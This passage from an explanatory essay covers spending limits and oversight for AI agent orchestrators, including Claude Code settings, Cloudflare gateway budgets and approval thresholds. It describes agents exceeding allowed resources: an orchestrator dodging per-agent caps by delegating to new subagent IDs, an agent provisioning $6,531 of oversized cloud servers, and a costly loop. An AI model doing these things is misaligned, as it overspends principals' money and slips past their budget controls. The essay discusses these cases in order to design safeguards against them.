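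Claude Code provides part of this. A user can list the subagents with a command, see which model each one is using, and open their transcripts. The subagents' requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so an orchestrator can't avoid those limits by delegating. Users can set a model and a maximum number of turns for each type of subagent. These settings don't include a dollar limit, and a turn limit is a poor substitute because one turn can cost far more than another. Users can also make nearly all subagents run on one model, which prevents the main agent from choosing a more expensive one for them.

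Dollar limits have become more common during 2026. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks for building agents and found that all eight could limit rounds and running time, but none had a cost budget. By September, Baker, writing for the software vendor Torii in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (2026), counted five new spending caps from companies that sell tokens.

In June, the internet company Cloudflare added dollar limits to its AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from a customer's software to the model providers (*Control AI costs with spend limits*, 2026). According to *Spend limits*, customers can label each request with an agent's ID and give every agent its own budget. When an agent reaches its limit, the gateway blocks its requests until the next period starts.

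A limit of this kind doesn't cap an orchestrator's total spending, because every new ID comes with a new budget. If each agent may spend $5, an orchestrator that starts 100 subagents under separate IDs may spend $500. In *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, an article about advertising agents, Popov insists that an agent must not be able to reset the count by handing its spending to a second agent. Cloudflare's customers can prevent this by adding a limit on the gateway's total spending, since the gateway checks every rule before it sends a request. They could also label all the subagents' requests with the same task ID and limit spending by task.

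The gateway has the same timing problem as Ye and Tan's contracts, because it records a request's cost only after the request finishes. Suppose a team has spent $99.90 of a $100 budget when 20 subagents each send a 50-cent request at once. The gateway may let all 20 through, which would bring the bill to $109.90.

A gateway also records only the requests that pass through it. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers, InfoQ, 2026) reports that an autonomous agent set up $6,531 of oversized cloud infrastructure in 24 hours in May 2026. A token limit would not have counted those charges. On Amazon's cloud service, a server started by an agent appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost takes about a day to appear in the billing data. A supervisor can therefore catch an expensive mistake earlier by setting alerts for new servers as well as for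 spending.

Optional spending limits protect only the people who set them. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an agent that got into a loop and reviewed the same data over and over while its user, the journalist Reed Albergotti, was travelling. He had never limited how often OpenAI's coding app, Codex, could charge him for another $5 of credit, and by the time he noticed, the loop had cost him almost $500. A default limit would have stopped the loop without requiring him to foresee it.

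A hard limit can also stop good work. If a job needs $11 and the harness stops it at $10, the principal may have paid $10 for nothing, unless the harness saves the unfinished work. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* discusses Apple's reported limit of $200 a day for each engineer and describes a compromise at the media agency PMG, where employees who reach their $50 daily limit more than once can get a larger budget or advice on using other models. An orchestrator could similarly pause at its limit, report what it had finished, and ask a person for more money.

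### Costs outside the token bill

Even a complete record of tokens leaves out the time people spend on the work. Suppose a person in the Fable and Haiku example has to check Haiku's work more carefully than they would Fable's. At $30 an hour, the $3.59 saving pays for about seven extra minutes of checking. If checking takes ten extra minutes, delegation makes the job more expensive, even though the token bill is 90 per cent lower.

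Some results may take too long to check. In October 2026, Willison asked Claude Code to write an extension to the database program SQLite, using a mode that coordinates a network of subagents. Claude Code worked for more than 12 hours. Willison wrote that reviewing the code wasn't remotely feasible, and that even following the documentation would take significant work. The token bill for such a project covers producing the code, but not checking whether it is reliable.

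People also spend time answering an orchestrator's questions, or lose time when they don't realize it is waiting. The developer Theo Browne, whose review Willison quotes, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could manage many subagents well but would stop to ask about obscure internal details. Two hours into building a video game level, it was waiting for him to say which of two video files one of its reviewers wrote to.

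These omissions matter more when wages are high relative to token spending. The game company Spawn reports spending over $3 million a month on tokens, 30 times its payroll, which implies a payroll of about $100,000. Leaving out all its employees' hours would understate the combined cost by only about 3 per cent. For the council, an hour of an officer's time could easily cost more than the whole refuse search.

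Contractors' time can go unrecorded in a different way. If an orchestrator pays a researcher a fixed $100 and writes a vague brief, the researcher may spend an extra three hours working out what it means. The bureau budget still shows $100. The extra work will affect the principal later if the researcher raises the price or turns down the next job. Until then, an orchestrator that looked only at its own accounts would have no reason to write better briefs.

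The token bill includes repeated work but usually doesn't identify it as repeated. If all five of the council's subagents read the same 10,000-token guide on refuse contracts, the bill shows 50,000 tokens of reading, without showing that 40,000 of them went to rereading the guide. Some repetition is worthwhile, such as a second check of an important price. A supervisor could find unnecessary repetition by comparing the files and pages that each subagent opened, which the harness can record.

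A manager can also commit a lot of money before anyone knows whether the work is any good. In Popov's example, an advertising agent with a budget of $200,000 moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of media, and the first useful sales figures take 48 hours to arrive. By then the agent has committed $48,000 to an untested decision without exceeding its budget. Popov proposes a second limit, such as $12,000 here, on what an agent may spend on a change before it shows agreed evidence or gets fresh approval. The same kind of limit would suit the allowances in a programme budget. In the two-month example, the principal could have released $200 of the $900 to the new team and held back the rest until a person had accepted the team's first results.
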